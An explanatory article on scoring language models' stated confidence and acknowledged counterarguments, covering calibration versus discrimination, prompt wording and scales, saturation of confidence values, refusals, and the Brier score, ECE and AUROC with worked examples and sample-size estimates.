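# Scoring Language Models on Stated Confidence and Acknowledged Counterarguments

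## What the two fields record and what they are meant to measure

A language-model evaluation puts a set of questions to a model and scores what comes back. Some evaluators keep two extra fields beside each answer. One is *stated confidence*, the number or verbal category a model gives when someone asks how likely its answer is to be correct. The other is a *counterargument flag*, a yes/no mark or short scale for whether the answer acknowledges arguments against its own position. An invented record with both fields might look like this:

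| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Which planet has the higher average surface temperature, Mercury or Venus? |
| Answer | Venus. Mercury is closer to the Sun, which is a reason to expect the opposite, but Venus has a thick carbon dioxide atmosphere that traps heat. |
| Confidence | 80 |
| Acknowledges counterarguments | yes |

An evaluator hopes to learn from the 80 how far to trust the answer without looking it up. If such numbers are informative, a company that deploys the model can send low-confidence answers to a person or a stronger model and let the others through. The evaluator hopes to learn from the "yes" how the model arrived at Venus, and in particular whether it weighed the obvious case for Mercury. A count of correct answers doesn't show this, because a model that weighed that case and a model that repeated a memorised fact both answer Venus. On contested questions, where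 informed people disagree and there is no answer key, the handling of counterarguments is one of the few things an evaluator can score.

### Four claims that such a record might support

On the simplest reading, the 80 is a forecast that the answer is probably right. *Calibration* is the agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct at that confidence. *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) defines a calibrated model as one that is right on 90% of the answers to which it assigns 90%. Calibration is a property of many records taken together, so one correct answer, Venus, cannot show whether 80 was the right number to give.

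The claim that a model knows how reliable it is requires more than good calibration. A model that writes 80 beside every answer and gets 80% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for finding the wrong answers. It lacks *discrimination*, which is how well stated confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones, whatever the absolute numbers. A model can also discriminate perfectly but be poorly calibrated. If it writes 99 beside every correct answer and 95 beside every wrong one, the numbers separate the two groups but badly overstate the chance that answers in the lower group are right. Even when calibration and discrimination are both good, "knows" may be too strong a word. The numbers might reflect how hard a question looks to anybody, and Lin and colleagues point out that a model could reach good calibration simply by imitating a well-calibrated person.

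A model's accuracy doesn't show whether its stated confidence is reliable either. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 four-option questions to fifteen commercial models and asked for a confidence from 0 to 100 on each answer. Five of the models got a worse confidence score than a guesser who picks at random and always states 25%, and several of those five had reasonable accuracy. The benchmark's headline contrast, that the most accurate model (82.7% correct) was not the best calibrated, is weaker evidence because that model and the best-calibrated one have confidence scores that are identical to three decimals.

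The record contains only a clause about Mercury's distance from the Sun. The model may have considered that point on the way to its answer, or it may have settled on Venus first and added the clause because good answers tend to contain one like it. The flag is marked "yes" in both cases, so it doesn't establish that the model considered the other side, though readers may take it that way.

A reader might also use the recorded confidence to predict what the model will do, expecting it to stand by Venus if it reported 80 but hold back if it reported 20. The number can predict this even when it is a poor guide to whether the answer is correct. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer questions and rate their confidence. He then showed them their own answers and let them pass the answer on to a fictitious user or say "I don't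 know". The ratings predicted that choice substantially better than they predicted whether the answer was correct.

Each claim therefore needs its own test. Comparing stated confidence with an answer key over many questions shows whether answers are correct about as often as the confidence implies (calibration) and whether wrong answers tend to get lower confidence than right ones (discrimination). A reader can confirm that a counterargument is in the text, but finding out whether it had any effect requires comparing the reasoning in answers with and without one, or altering the counterargument and seeing what changes. The commit-or-abstain test measures conduct by having the model answer a question, then choose whether to give that answer or say it does not know.

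### Why evaluators pair confidence with counterarguments

Stephen Toulmin's theory of argument gives a good reason to keep the two fields side by side. In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), the philosopher held that the traditional division of arguments into premises and conclusion was too coarse, and he modeled a finer one on the law courts. *The Toulmin Argument Model in Artificial Intelligence* (Verheij, 2009) lays out his best-known example, which moves from the fact that Harry was born in Bermuda to the claim that he is a British subject. The *warrant* connecting them is the general rule that people born in Bermuda will generally be British subjects. Statutes back this rule. Because the rule has exceptions, the claim needs a *qualifier*, here "presumably", to mark how strongly the argument supports it. It also needs a *rebuttal*, which states the circumstances in which the claim would fail,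 such as if Harry's parents were aliens or he had become a naturalized American.

The qualifier "presumably" is needed because of the exceptions in the rebuttal, under which Harry would not be British. In the Venus record, the 80 roughly corresponds to the qualifier and the remark about Mercury to the rebuttal. Without both fields, a reader would have to guess either the reason for the missing 20 points or how much the counterargument should count.

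An answer that raises an objection and rebuts it should carry more confidence, while one that leaves the objection standing should carry less. In a passage that Verheij quotes, Toulmin says the fact that Harry's parents were not aliens sets aside one possible rebuttal and so tends to confirm the presumption. The counterargument flag therefore has no fixed relation to the confidence number, and an evaluator who treats high confidence beside an acknowledged counterargument as a contradiction will mark down some of the best answers.

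Toulmin's terms match the two fields only loosely in places. His rebuttal is a condition under which the warrant would not apply. For Venus, that might be "unless its bright clouds reflect so much sunlight that too little heat gets in to trap". Mercury's closeness to the Sun is instead an argument for the rival answer, but a counterargument flag counts both. His qualifier also describes the strength of the particular argument given, whereas stated confidence is about the answer. A model can give a weak argument for a well-established fact and still be justified in stating a confidence of 99.

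Some current evaluations also build on Toulmin's model of argument. *ReportLogic* (Zhao, Huan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for long model-written research reports, takes several of its criteria from Toulmin and combines his last two elements into one, "Qualifiers & Counterpoints". This criterion covers whether a report limits its conclusions through uncertainty, boundary conditions or salient alternatives. Because these are listed as alternatives, a report could presumably do well through careful wording without ever mentioning an opposing view. Recording stated confidence and acknowledged counterarguments in separate fields would show the difference.

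### Who fills in the fields

A flag is hard to interpret without a record of who set it. A *self-set flag* comes from the answering model. A *graded flag* comes from a *grader*, a person or separate model that scores the answer against written criteria. A self-set flag can't substitute for a graded one, because a model can write "yes" under an answer that contains no counterargument.

Graders have to distinguish counterarguments from *hedging*, which is language that weakens a claim, such as caveats and expressions of doubt. "Probably Venus, though planetary science is complicated and I could be mistaken" only hedges, because it gives no reason to think the answer is Mercury. The answer in the record does give such a reason, without hedging.

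A grader may also report confidence, which belongs in a separate column. The 80 is the answering model's confidence that Venus is correct. If a grading model says it is 95% sure of its "yes", the 95 is its confidence that the text acknowledges a counterargument, and it could be just as appropriate if the answer were wrong. An evaluator checks the 80 against the answer key and the 95 against other readers' verdicts, which can vary a good deal. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of how people and models grade open-text legal answers, cites a 1968 study in which 17 American law professors marked the same essays without a scoring guide. A single professor's grades had a reliability of 0.58, where 1 would be perfect, and the average of all 17 reached 0.96.

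Each of the two fields has *construct validity* if it measures the quality in its name. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) traces formal tests of this to psychology, where researchers needed measures of things they could not verify directly, such as personality. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) takes two core checks from a 1955 paper by Cronbach and Meehl. Scores for the same quality should rise and fall together (convergent validity), and they should be less closely related to scores for other qualities (discriminant validity). Different graders' counterargument flags should therefore agree, and the flags should be more closely related to signs of careful reasoning than to the length of an answer.

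Agreement alone is not enough to show that a score is valid, since two graders can both favor long answers. Nagl treats a grader's agreement with human graders as evidence of validity but not proof, and considers a score valid for a given use when evidence supports each step from the answer to the decision. By that standard, a score of 80 might be good enough for choosing which answers a person should check first, but not nearly good enough for releasing the rest unchecked.

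### Where the practice came from

Research on stated confidence largely starts in 2022, when Lin and colleagues claimed to be the first to show a model stating *calibrated* confidence in its answers. They acknowledge that Gwern Branwen had already got GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest language model, to express uncertainty about trivia answers in 2020. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 10,000 arithmetic problems, mostly addition and subtraction, each paired with GPT-3's own answer and a confidence label. The label was GPT-3's actual success rate on problems of that type, so the model was trained to state lower confidence on the types it got wrong more often. They then tested it on unfamiliar types of arithmetic problem, and the calibration partly transferred. On questions with many correct answers, such as naming a prime below 100, its stated confidence had an average squared error of 22.0 on a scale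 of 0 to 100, against 34.1 for one fixed number carried over from training. On multiplication and division it did no better than the fixed number (15.5 against 15.3).

Two months later, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) reported a broader set of experiments on Anthropic's models. Its main results come from token probabilities and a trained predictor, though readers sometimes take them as evidence about stated confidence. In one method, the researchers showed the model an answer it had proposed, asked whether the answer was true or false, and recorded the probability the model gave to the token for "true". These probabilities were reasonably calibrated when the prompt included a few worked examples; without examples they were poorly calibrated and tended to sit near 50%. In another method, the researchers trained an extra output on the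 model to predict, before any answer was proposed, whether the model would get a question right. They also tried asking in plain language for a percentage, but saw no major gains in early experiments and set that approach aside.

The extra output bears directly on whether a model knows its own reliability. After training on trivia alone, the output was higher for a question the model could answer than for one it could not about 86% of the time on new trivia questions and 62% of the time on grade-school maths problems, compared with 50% by chance. Kadavath and colleagues also tested whether the output only reflected how hard questions are in general. They took two models of similar ability with different training data and found each somewhat better at predicting its own successes than the other's. The effect was small, but this kind of evidence is needed to say that a model knows its own reliability.

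Those findings need to be checked again for later models, because training changes how a model's confidence relates to its accuracy. Kadavath and colleagues saw that a model tuned on human preferences looked badly miscalibrated until they rescaled its token probabilities. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that models without calibration training state confidence values that cluster at a few points on the scale, and that these values separate errors from correct answers less well than the models' own token probabilities do. Training can also improve calibration. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), calibration training cut the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy barely changed (0.345 to 0.358).

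Ordinary training for reasoning also shifts confidence. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained one base model in three ways on the same maths problems. The version trained by reinforcement learning had useful confidence at the end of its reasoning but worse-than-chance confidence at the start. The version that learned from a teacher model's corrections to its own attempts had its most useful confidence at the start. The researchers measured confidence from token probabilities, so these results are only indirect evidence about stated confidence. Newer models are not necessarily better calibrated either. In the comparison by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, the worst-calibrated of the fifteen models was one of Google's most recent, which ranked below models from the company's previous generation. They caution that their numbers may partly reflect how the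 prompt frames the request for confidence.

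## Asking a model for its confidence

The confidence a model states can depend on how the evaluator asks for it. The evaluator has to decide what the number refers to, what scale to use, whether to ask for it before or after the answer, whether to ask in a separate call, and whether to let the model reason first.

Later work often cites two 2023 papers on this subject. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues studied models tuned on human feedback. According to Cacioli's *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), Tian and colleagues found that the confidence these models stated could be better calibrated than the probabilities the models assigned to their answers, but was still too high under simple prompts. In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues tried various ways of prompting, sampling and combining answers. According to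 ffrench-Constant and colleagues, Xiong and colleagues also found that stated confidence was often too high, though calibration tended to improve as models became more capable.

Asking now seems to compare less favourably with using token probabilities. Kumaran tested four models that answered without reasoning, after rescaling their token probabilities on a separate set of questions. He measured AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one (0.5 is no better than chance). Token probabilities scored 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.53 to 0.65 for confidence stated as a labelled class and 0.51 to 0.68 for confidence stated as a number from 0 to 100. The 2023 result concerned calibration rather than discrimination, so this doesn't overturn it. Asking is also still the only option for many commercial models, because their providers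 don't release token probabilities.

### What the number refers to

If a model answers "Venus" and writes 80 beside it, the number could mean an 80% chance that Venus is correct, a fairly strong opinion, or a fairly good argument. We can check only the first against an answer key. Strength of opinion might be worth recording on a contested question, such as whether a city should ban cars from its centre, but no later event would show that 80 was too high. A grader would have to check a rating of the argument. An evaluator who wants strength of opinion or quality of argument should ask for it by name and store it in its own column.

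A prompt that asks only for "confidence" can be interpreted in more than one way. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) compared scales using prompts in which the bottom of the scale meant "no confidence at all" and the top meant "absolute certainty". Under that wording, a model guessing among four options could reasonably write 0, even though it has a 25% chance of being right. A calibration measure would then count the 0 as underconfident.

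The ConfidenceBench prompt avoids this problem. It calls for the probability that the answer is correct, as a whole number from 0 to 100, and defines 100 as complete certainty, 50 as a coin flip and 25 as a random guess among the four options. The model returns the letter and the number together in a fixed format, which the prompt illustrates with the letter A and a probability of 75.

Kumaran's prompt asks for confidence in words instead. He shows the model the question, the options and its own earlier answer, then asks it to place its confidence that the answer is correct in one of ten classes. The classes run from "No chance" (0 to 0.1) and "Really unlikely" (0.1 to 0.2) up to "Highly likely" (0.8 to 0.9) and "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1.0). The model must reply with only the class name. Kumaran converts each class to its midpoint, so "Almost certain" becomes 0.95. *Causal Evidence that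 Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) also uses ten ordered classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

Both prompts concern the answer the model chose. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) instead has the model rate its confidence in each of four options in turn. This shows whether the model gives low numbers to wrong options, which an evaluator rarely sees when the model rates only its own choice. The method takes four ratings per question, and because the model never picks an option, there is no accuracy figure to compare them with.

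### The scale

A confidence score from 0 to 100 converts directly into a probability. Labelled classes also convert if each has a stated probability range. On a five-point scale without ranges, the evaluator has to assign a probability to each point, and two models may use 4 for different levels of confidence. Such a scale can still be used to rank answers, but many will tie because there are only five levels.

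Dai and Wang tested how much the choice matters by giving six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, about 3,100 questions on general knowledge, school maths and common misconceptions, and changing only the range in the confidence instruction. They also tested a seventh, smaller model in the comparison of scale lengths. Their main measure was the M-ratio, which is 1 when confidence captures all the available information about correctness and lower when some is lost. The table gives the M-ratio for four of the models.

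| Scale | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | LLaMA-4 Maverick | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| 0–10 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.61 |
| 0–20 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| 0–50 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| 0–100 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.62 |

All seven models did best on 0–20, and Dai and Wang recommend it as an alternative to 0–100, but the evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. Their measure splits answers into high and low confidence at 0.9 or 0.95 of the scale. On 0–5, only a 5 clears either threshold, so the measure itself may explain some of that scale's low score. They also report a lower average gap between confidence and accuracy on 0–20, but this depends on how they group the answers. With groups of equal width, GPT-5.2's gap on general knowledge falls from 0.082 on 0–100 to 0.054 on 0–20, but with groups of equal size it falls only from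 0.051 to 0.048. Some of the accuracy figures also look odd. For example, GPT-5.2 gets only 78% of the grade-school maths problems right, which is low for a model of its generation. A 0–20 scale is worth trying in a pilot, but this preprint alone isn't a strong enough reason to make it the default.

Raising the bottom of the scale is a bad idea. Models normally answer between 60 and 100, but when Dai and Wang limited the scale to that range, the answers stayed near the top instead of spreading out, and GPT-5.2's M-ratio fell from 0.92 to 0.69. On an unusual scale from 3 to 38, between 8.6% and 21.2% of replies, depending on the model, fell clearly outside the range.

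Other changes of wording made little difference, though Dai and Wang tested them only on GPT-5.2 and one set of questions. Telling the model to act as a calibrated forecaster had a negligible effect, and reversing the labels at the ends of the scale lowered the M-ratio slightly. Requiring a whole number does seem worthwhile, because about 8% of replies in their pilot runs without that requirement contained a decimal or a range such as "85–90".

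Whether labelled classes work better than numbers seems to depend on the model and on how the evaluator asks. In Kumaran's study, the AUROC ranges for the two formats overlap almost completely. Classes did give useful answers in one case where numbers failed, Gemma 4 31B on the science questions of MMLU-Pro, because nearly all of the numeric answers were 100.

Confidence classes failed badly in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Cacioli, 2026). Cacioli gave seven small models 524 trivia questions, once with a request for a 0–100 confidence rating and once with a ten-class prompt worded much like Kumaran's. Models scored between 59% and 76% with the numeric request, but accuracy fell to between 0.2% and 4.2% in five of them (the abstract gives six) with the class prompt. A likely reason is that Cacioli put the request in the system prompt, which a model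 reads before the question, so he was asking the models to rate "the answer above" before they had given one. Kumaran asks for the class in a separate call, when the model can see its answer.

### Before or after the answer, and in which call

Confidence before an answer and confidence after it are estimates of different things. In the terms of *CALIBER* (2026), the first is the probability of success given only the question:

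P(correct | question)

The second also takes account of what the model has since produced:

P(correct | question, reasoning, answer)

A model might give itself a 60% chance of getting a long multiplication right, then work it through, check the result and state 95% confidence. Both numbers could be well calibrated, so an evaluator should record them separately.

Asking a model for its confidence after it answers is usually better for judging that answer. Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, asked seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, for their confidence before and after answering factual, logical and mathematical questions. Confidence stated afterwards was better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones in nearly all settings. The gains were generally modest and were largest in maths, where working through a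 problem can expose a difficulty that isn't apparent from the question. Asking beforehand still makes sense if the evaluator wants to know whether a system could send hard questions elsewhere before the model answers them.

With the answer first, the evaluator can ask for the number in the same reply, as ffrench-Constant and colleagues do, or in a second call, as Kumaran does. One reply is cheaper and resembles how most products would collect the number. But the confidence instruction is then in the prompt when the model answers, which can do a lot of damage to the answer, as Cacioli's class prompt shows. A second call leaves the answer unchanged and lets the evaluator try several scales on the same answers, as Kumaran did to compare classes with numbers, so that any difference in the results comes from the scale.

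A second call may introduce its own bias, because the prompt presents the answer as the model's own. An evaluator can test for this by presenting the same answers to the model without saying who gave them and comparing the ratings.

### With or without reasoning

A model can reason about the question before answering, or about its confidence before giving the number. Reasoning about the question is part of the system being tested, so the evaluation should set it up as it will be in the intended use. This reasoning may also improve calibration. In ConfidenceBench, GPT-5 had a better confidence score at standard reasoning effort than at low, with no further gain at high.

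Like Kumaran, Dai and Wang ask for the confidence value without any explanation. They accept that an explanation might improve calibration, but left it out to isolate the effect of the scale. A strict format also stops the model from surrounding the number with caveats that a program can't read. For reasoning models, Kumaran includes the earlier reasoning in the confidence call, so the model can use it without writing more.

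The amount of reasoning may affect stated confidence. In the one reasoning model among Cacioli's seven, longer reasoning was correlated with lower stated confidence (−0.41, or −0.36 after adjusting for question difficulty). The length of the text might lower the confidence directly. Cacioli also offers a simpler explanation, that hard questions take more words and rightly get lower confidence.

### Pile-ups and round numbers

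The most common failure is for a model to give most of its answers a confidence near the top of the scale. With the numeric prompt, the seven models Cacioli tested gave a confidence of 95 or more on 91.7% of answers on average, and the lowest figure for any model was 72.4%. Two of the models never gave a confidence below 50 in more than 500 answers. In his other study, Cacioli found a ceiling rate of 97.7% in Gemma 3 4B, which got only 57.2% of the questions right.

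Recalibration can't fix such data, because lowering every 95 to 57 corrects the average but doesn't help separate correct answers from incorrect ones. AUROC can hide the problem. It ranged from 0.527 to 0.683 in the seven-model study, modestly above chance, but Cacioli points out that nearly all of the margin above chance came from the small share of answers below the ceiling.

Larger models can fail in the same way. More than 98% of Gemma 4 31B's numeric confidence ratings on MMLU-Pro were exactly 100, although none of the four models that Kumaran tested on that benchmark without reasoning got half the questions right. He left those ratings out of his analysis.

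A model whose stated confidences pile up may still have information about its own reliability. Averaged over Cacioli's seven models, confidence was still lower on harder questions (a correlation of 0.50 with how easy the question was). Kale trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of five open models to predict whether an answer was correct. On factual and logical questions, the classifiers' calibration error was just over half that of the models' stated confidence. The classifiers had an advantage because they learned from answers marked right or wrong, but the result suggests that prompting fails to draw out some useful information.

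Favouring round numbers is a milder form of clustering. On the 0–100 scale, the three most common values made up between 78.2% and 92.1% of each model's answers in Dai and Wang's tests, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 values. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave exactly 100 on 68.4% of questions and was right on 79% of those. GPT-5.2 favoured 95 and was right 85% of the time when it gave that number. A difference between 94 and 95 probably means very little.

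Naming a confidence value in the prompt may also make models more likely to give it. The worst-calibrated model in ConfidenceBench gave nearly all its answers a confidence either near 25, which the prompt defines as a guess, or between 80 and 100.

### Refusals and unreadable replies

ffrench-Constant and colleagues count a reply as a refusal if they can't extract a letter from A to D, whether the model declined on policy grounds, said it was unsure or wrote free text. GPT-5 Nano had the highest refusal rate, at 18.7%. Most refusals came on questions about the exact wording of well-known books, usually because the model declined to reproduce copyrighted text.

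They score each refusal as a randomly chosen letter with a confidence of 25%. If they dropped refusals, a model that declined the hardest questions would keep only the easier ones and look better calibrated than it is. Their measure is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with lower scores better. A random guess at 25% has an expected score of

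0.25 × (1 − 0.25)² + 0.75 × (0 − 0.25)² = 0.1875

If a model scores 0.10 on 80 questions and refuses 20, dropping the refusals leaves its score at 0.10, while the 25% rule raises it to 0.1175.

The rule has its own drawbacks. A model that declines for copyright reasons may be able to supply the word, so the 25% doesn't estimate its confidence. A badly overconfident model could improve its score by refusing more often, since 0.1875 is better than it would get by answering. The rule also has no obvious equivalent for open-ended questions, where a random guess has almost no chance of being right. Evaluators should therefore publish the refusal rate beside the score and, ideally, the score with refusals left out.

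Missing confidence values can also be more common on questions the model gets right. In Cacioli's data, parsing failed on 18.8% of correct answers and 10.1% of wrong ones. Dropping the answers with missing values would make a model look less accurate than it is.

### A pilot check

Before the main evaluation, it helps to run the exact prompt on a few hundred questions and plot how often the model gives each confidence value. When Cacioli split his 524 questions into random halves, both halves led to the same verdict on all 14 combinations of model and prompt, so about 260 questions may be enough to detect a collapsed scale. The pilot needs many questions that the model gets wrong, because confidence values clustered near 100 could be accurate on an easy set.

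Cacioli's first screening rule is a convenient way to flag suspect confidence signals. He rejects a signal if it has fewer than three distinct values, or if more than 95% of the values fall on the same side of 50. The second condition is too strict to apply automatically, since a model whose stated confidence ranges from 55 to 99 could still separate right answers from wrong ones. Measuring the share of answers given the most common confidence value catches the Gemma 4 case without rejecting such a model.

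If nearly all the confidence values are the same, the next step is to rerun the pilot on the same questions with a different scale. Labelled classes in a separate call are a sensible first alternative, followed by a 0–20 scale. Each rerun also needs an accuracy check against a run with no confidence request, because the new prompt may spread out the confidence values but make the answers less accurate.

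## Scoring stated confidence against correct answers

To score stated confidence, an evaluator needs two values for each question: the model's stated confidence *p*, between 0 and 1, and the outcome *y*, which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The standard measures all use only these two values, but they can rank the same two models differently.

| | Confidence on the six correct answers | Confidence on the four wrong answers |
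|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 60% |
| Model B | 90% | 70% |

Model A's confidence matches its accuracy exactly, but a reader can't use it to tell which four answers to check. Model B is too confident overall, but a person who checked every answer with stated confidence below 80% would catch all four errors without checking any correct ones.

### Four measures

The *signed calibration gap* is average confidence minus accuracy:

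gap = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)

A positive gap means overconfidence. Model A's gap is 0.60 − 0.60 = 0, and Model B's is 0.82 − 0.60 = 0.22. Errors in opposite directions cancel, so the gap is a better guide to a problem's direction than to its size. For example, Model B's 0.22 combines overconfidence on its wrong answers with slight underconfidence on its right ones.

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) prevents some of this cancelling. The evaluator sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the absolute difference between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the differences, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

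ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

All of Model A's answers fall into one bin where accuracy and confidence are both 0.6, so its ECE is 0. Model B's answers fall into two bins, so its ECE is 0.6 × |1 − 0.9| + 0.4 × |0 − 0.7| = 0.34. Evaluators often plot the same bins as a *reliability diagram*, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence.

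Glenn Brier proposed the *Brier score* in 1950 for weather forecasts:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Model A scores 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24, and Model B scores 0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.7² = 0.202.

*AUROC* compares correct answers with wrong ones:

AUROC = P(correct answer has higher confidence) + ½ P(tie)

Pairing each of the six correct answers with each of the four wrong ones gives 24 pairs. Model B states higher confidence in the correct answer in all 24, for an AUROC of 1.0, while Model A states equal confidence in both answers in every pair, for an AUROC of 0.5.

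| Measure | Best value | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed gap | 0 | 0 | 0.22 |
| ECE | 0 | 0 | 0.34 |
| Brier score | 0 | 0.24 | 0.202 |
| AUROC | 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Model A gets a perfect ECE because ECE only compares averages within bins, a weakness that *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* also notes. A developer could exploit this by measuring a model's accuracy once and printing that number beside every answer.

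AUROC has the opposite weakness, because it depends only on the order of the confidence values. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) therefore reports it with ECE and the Brier score.

Whether calibration or ranking matters more should depend on how the numbers will be used. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, consider ranking less useful for deployment than numbers that are meaningful in themselves. That seems right when a person reads "90%" beside an answer and acts on it. But a company that sends its least confident fifth of answers to a human reviewer needs only the ranking. Miscalibration is also easier to fix than poor ranking. An evaluator could use a separate set of marked questions to learn that Model B's 70% means "probably wrong" and convert the number accordingly, but no such conversion would improve Model A's ranking.

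### Splitting the Brier score

The Brier score responds to both calibration and discrimination, and it is possible to separate the two. Group the answers by the exact confidence stated, so that group *k* holds all the answers at confidence p_k. Then

Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

where

reliability = Σ (n_k / N) × (p_k − accuracy_k)²

resolution = Σ (n_k / N) × (accuracy_k − overall accuracy)²

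uncertainty = overall accuracy × (1 − overall accuracy)

A lower reliability term is better, despite the name, because it measures how far confidence is from accuracy within each group. Resolution measures how much accuracy differs between groups, so higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on how many questions the model got right.

| | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
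| Model A | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Model B | 0.202 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.202 |

Model B's resolution is as high as it can be at 60% accuracy, so its whole Brier score comes from poor calibration. Changing its confidence values of 90 to 100 and its values of 70 to 0 would reduce the score to zero. The split is exact only when all the answers in a group share the same confidence value, so with broad bins the three terms will not combine to exactly the Brier score.

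The uncertainty term also explains why raw Brier scores are a poor way to compare the confidence of models that differ in accuracy. A model that gets 90% of questions right and always states 90% has a Brier score of 0.09. That is less than half of Model B's 0.202, even though its confidence is as useless for finding errors as Model A's. A *skill score* corrects for this by comparing the model with a version of itself that always states its own overall accuracy:

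skill = 1 − Brier / [accuracy × (1 − accuracy)]

A score of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than the constant, and a negative score is worse. Model A gets 0. Model B gets 1 − 0.202/0.24 = 0.158. That score is modest for a model that separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, because overconfidence cancels most of the benefit. Skill scores become unstable when accuracy is close to 100%, because the denominator is then very small.

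### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule is *proper* if reporting one's true estimate gives the best expected score. Some natural-looking rules are not proper. One is the linear score 1 − |p − y|, where p is the stated confidence, y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, and higher scores are better. If a model estimates a 70% chance that its answer is correct and reports 70%, its expected score is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. If it reports 100%, it scores 1 when it is right and 0 when it is wrong, so its expected score is 0.70. Under this rule, the best report for any estimate above 50% is 100%.

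Squaring the error removes the incentive to exaggerate. If the true estimate is *q* and the model reports *p*, the expected Brier score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The model can't change the second term, and the first is smallest when p = q. If the model estimates a 70% chance that its answer is correct, reporting 70% gives an expected Brier score of 0.21, while reporting 100% gives 0.30. The logarithmic score is also proper, but a single wrong answer at 100% makes it infinite, which is awkward because some models often state 100%.

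ECE doesn't reward an informative report over an uninformative one. A model might have a 90% chance of being right on half of its questions and a 30% chance on the other half. It could report those two numbers or report 60% throughout, and over enough questions both would give an ECE of 0. The Brier score is better for the two numbers (0.15) than for the constant (0.24).

ffrench-Constant and colleagues chose the Brier score for ConfidenceBench because it "incentivises truthful probability reporting". Their prompt doesn't mention how they will score the number, though, so the model has no stated incentive to respond to. In an evaluation like this, propriety mainly protects the comparison between models, because a developer can't improve a well-calibrated model's expected score by exaggerating its confidence. The incentive acts on the model itself when developers use the score in training.

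### How bins and sample size affect the results

The choice of bins can change an ECE a lot. With two bins, for confidence below and above 50%, all ten of Model B's answers fall into the upper bin. Its ECE drops from 0.34 to 0.22, the same as its signed gap, because underconfidence on its correct answers now cancels part of the overconfidence on its wrong ones. Merging bins can never raise ECE, so a developer who wants a lower figure can merge them.

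The same problem shows up in real results. With ten equal-width bins, ffrench-Constant and colleagues report ECEs of 0.069 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.086 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, so the two look similar. With a smoothed curve instead of bins, the figures are 0.059 and 0.115. Dai and Wang's results on confidence scales also depended on how they grouped the answers. Since most models use only a few confidence values, a sensible rule is to give each common value its own bin and merge rare values with their neighbours. The evaluator should fix the rule before looking at the results and publish it with the score.

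Small samples push ECE upwards. If Model A really has a 60% chance of answering each question correctly, it will get exactly six out of ten right only about a quarter of the time. On the other sets of ten, its ECE will be above zero even though its confidence is perfectly calibrated. Its average ECE over many sets of ten would be about 0.12.

Standard sampling formulas roughly estimate how many questions an evaluation needs. The first three columns of results in this table assume 60% accuracy. The accuracy and Brier columns give 95% margins of error, and the AUROC column gives the range where an uninformative confidence signal with few ties would score 95% of the time. The last column is the average ECE of a perfectly calibrated model whose answers are spread evenly over ten confidence bins.

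| Questions | Accuracy | Brier score of Model B | AUROC of useless confidence | ECE with perfect calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | ±0.068 | ±0.033 | 0.42 to 0.58 | 0.07 |
| 500 | ±0.043 | ±0.021 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.045 |
| 1,000 | ±0.030 | ±0.015 | 0.46 to 0.54 | 0.03 |
| 2,500 | ±0.019 | ±0.009 | 0.48 to 0.52 | 0.02 |

Two hundred questions are enough to detect severe overconfidence, but not to rank models with similar scores. About 1,000 is a reasonable minimum for a published figure. Detecting a difference of 0.02 between two Brier scores also takes roughly 1,000 questions if both models' squared errors vary as much as Model B's and are uncorrelated with each other. If the models tend to do well and badly on the same questions, an evaluator who compares them question by question needs fewer.

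The number of wrong answers matters as much as the total for AUROC. A model that gets 95% of 200 questions right leaves only ten errors to compare with the correct answers, so confidence scores unrelated to correctness could produce an AUROC anywhere from about 0.32 to 0.68. Evaluating an accurate model therefore requires harder questions or many more of them.

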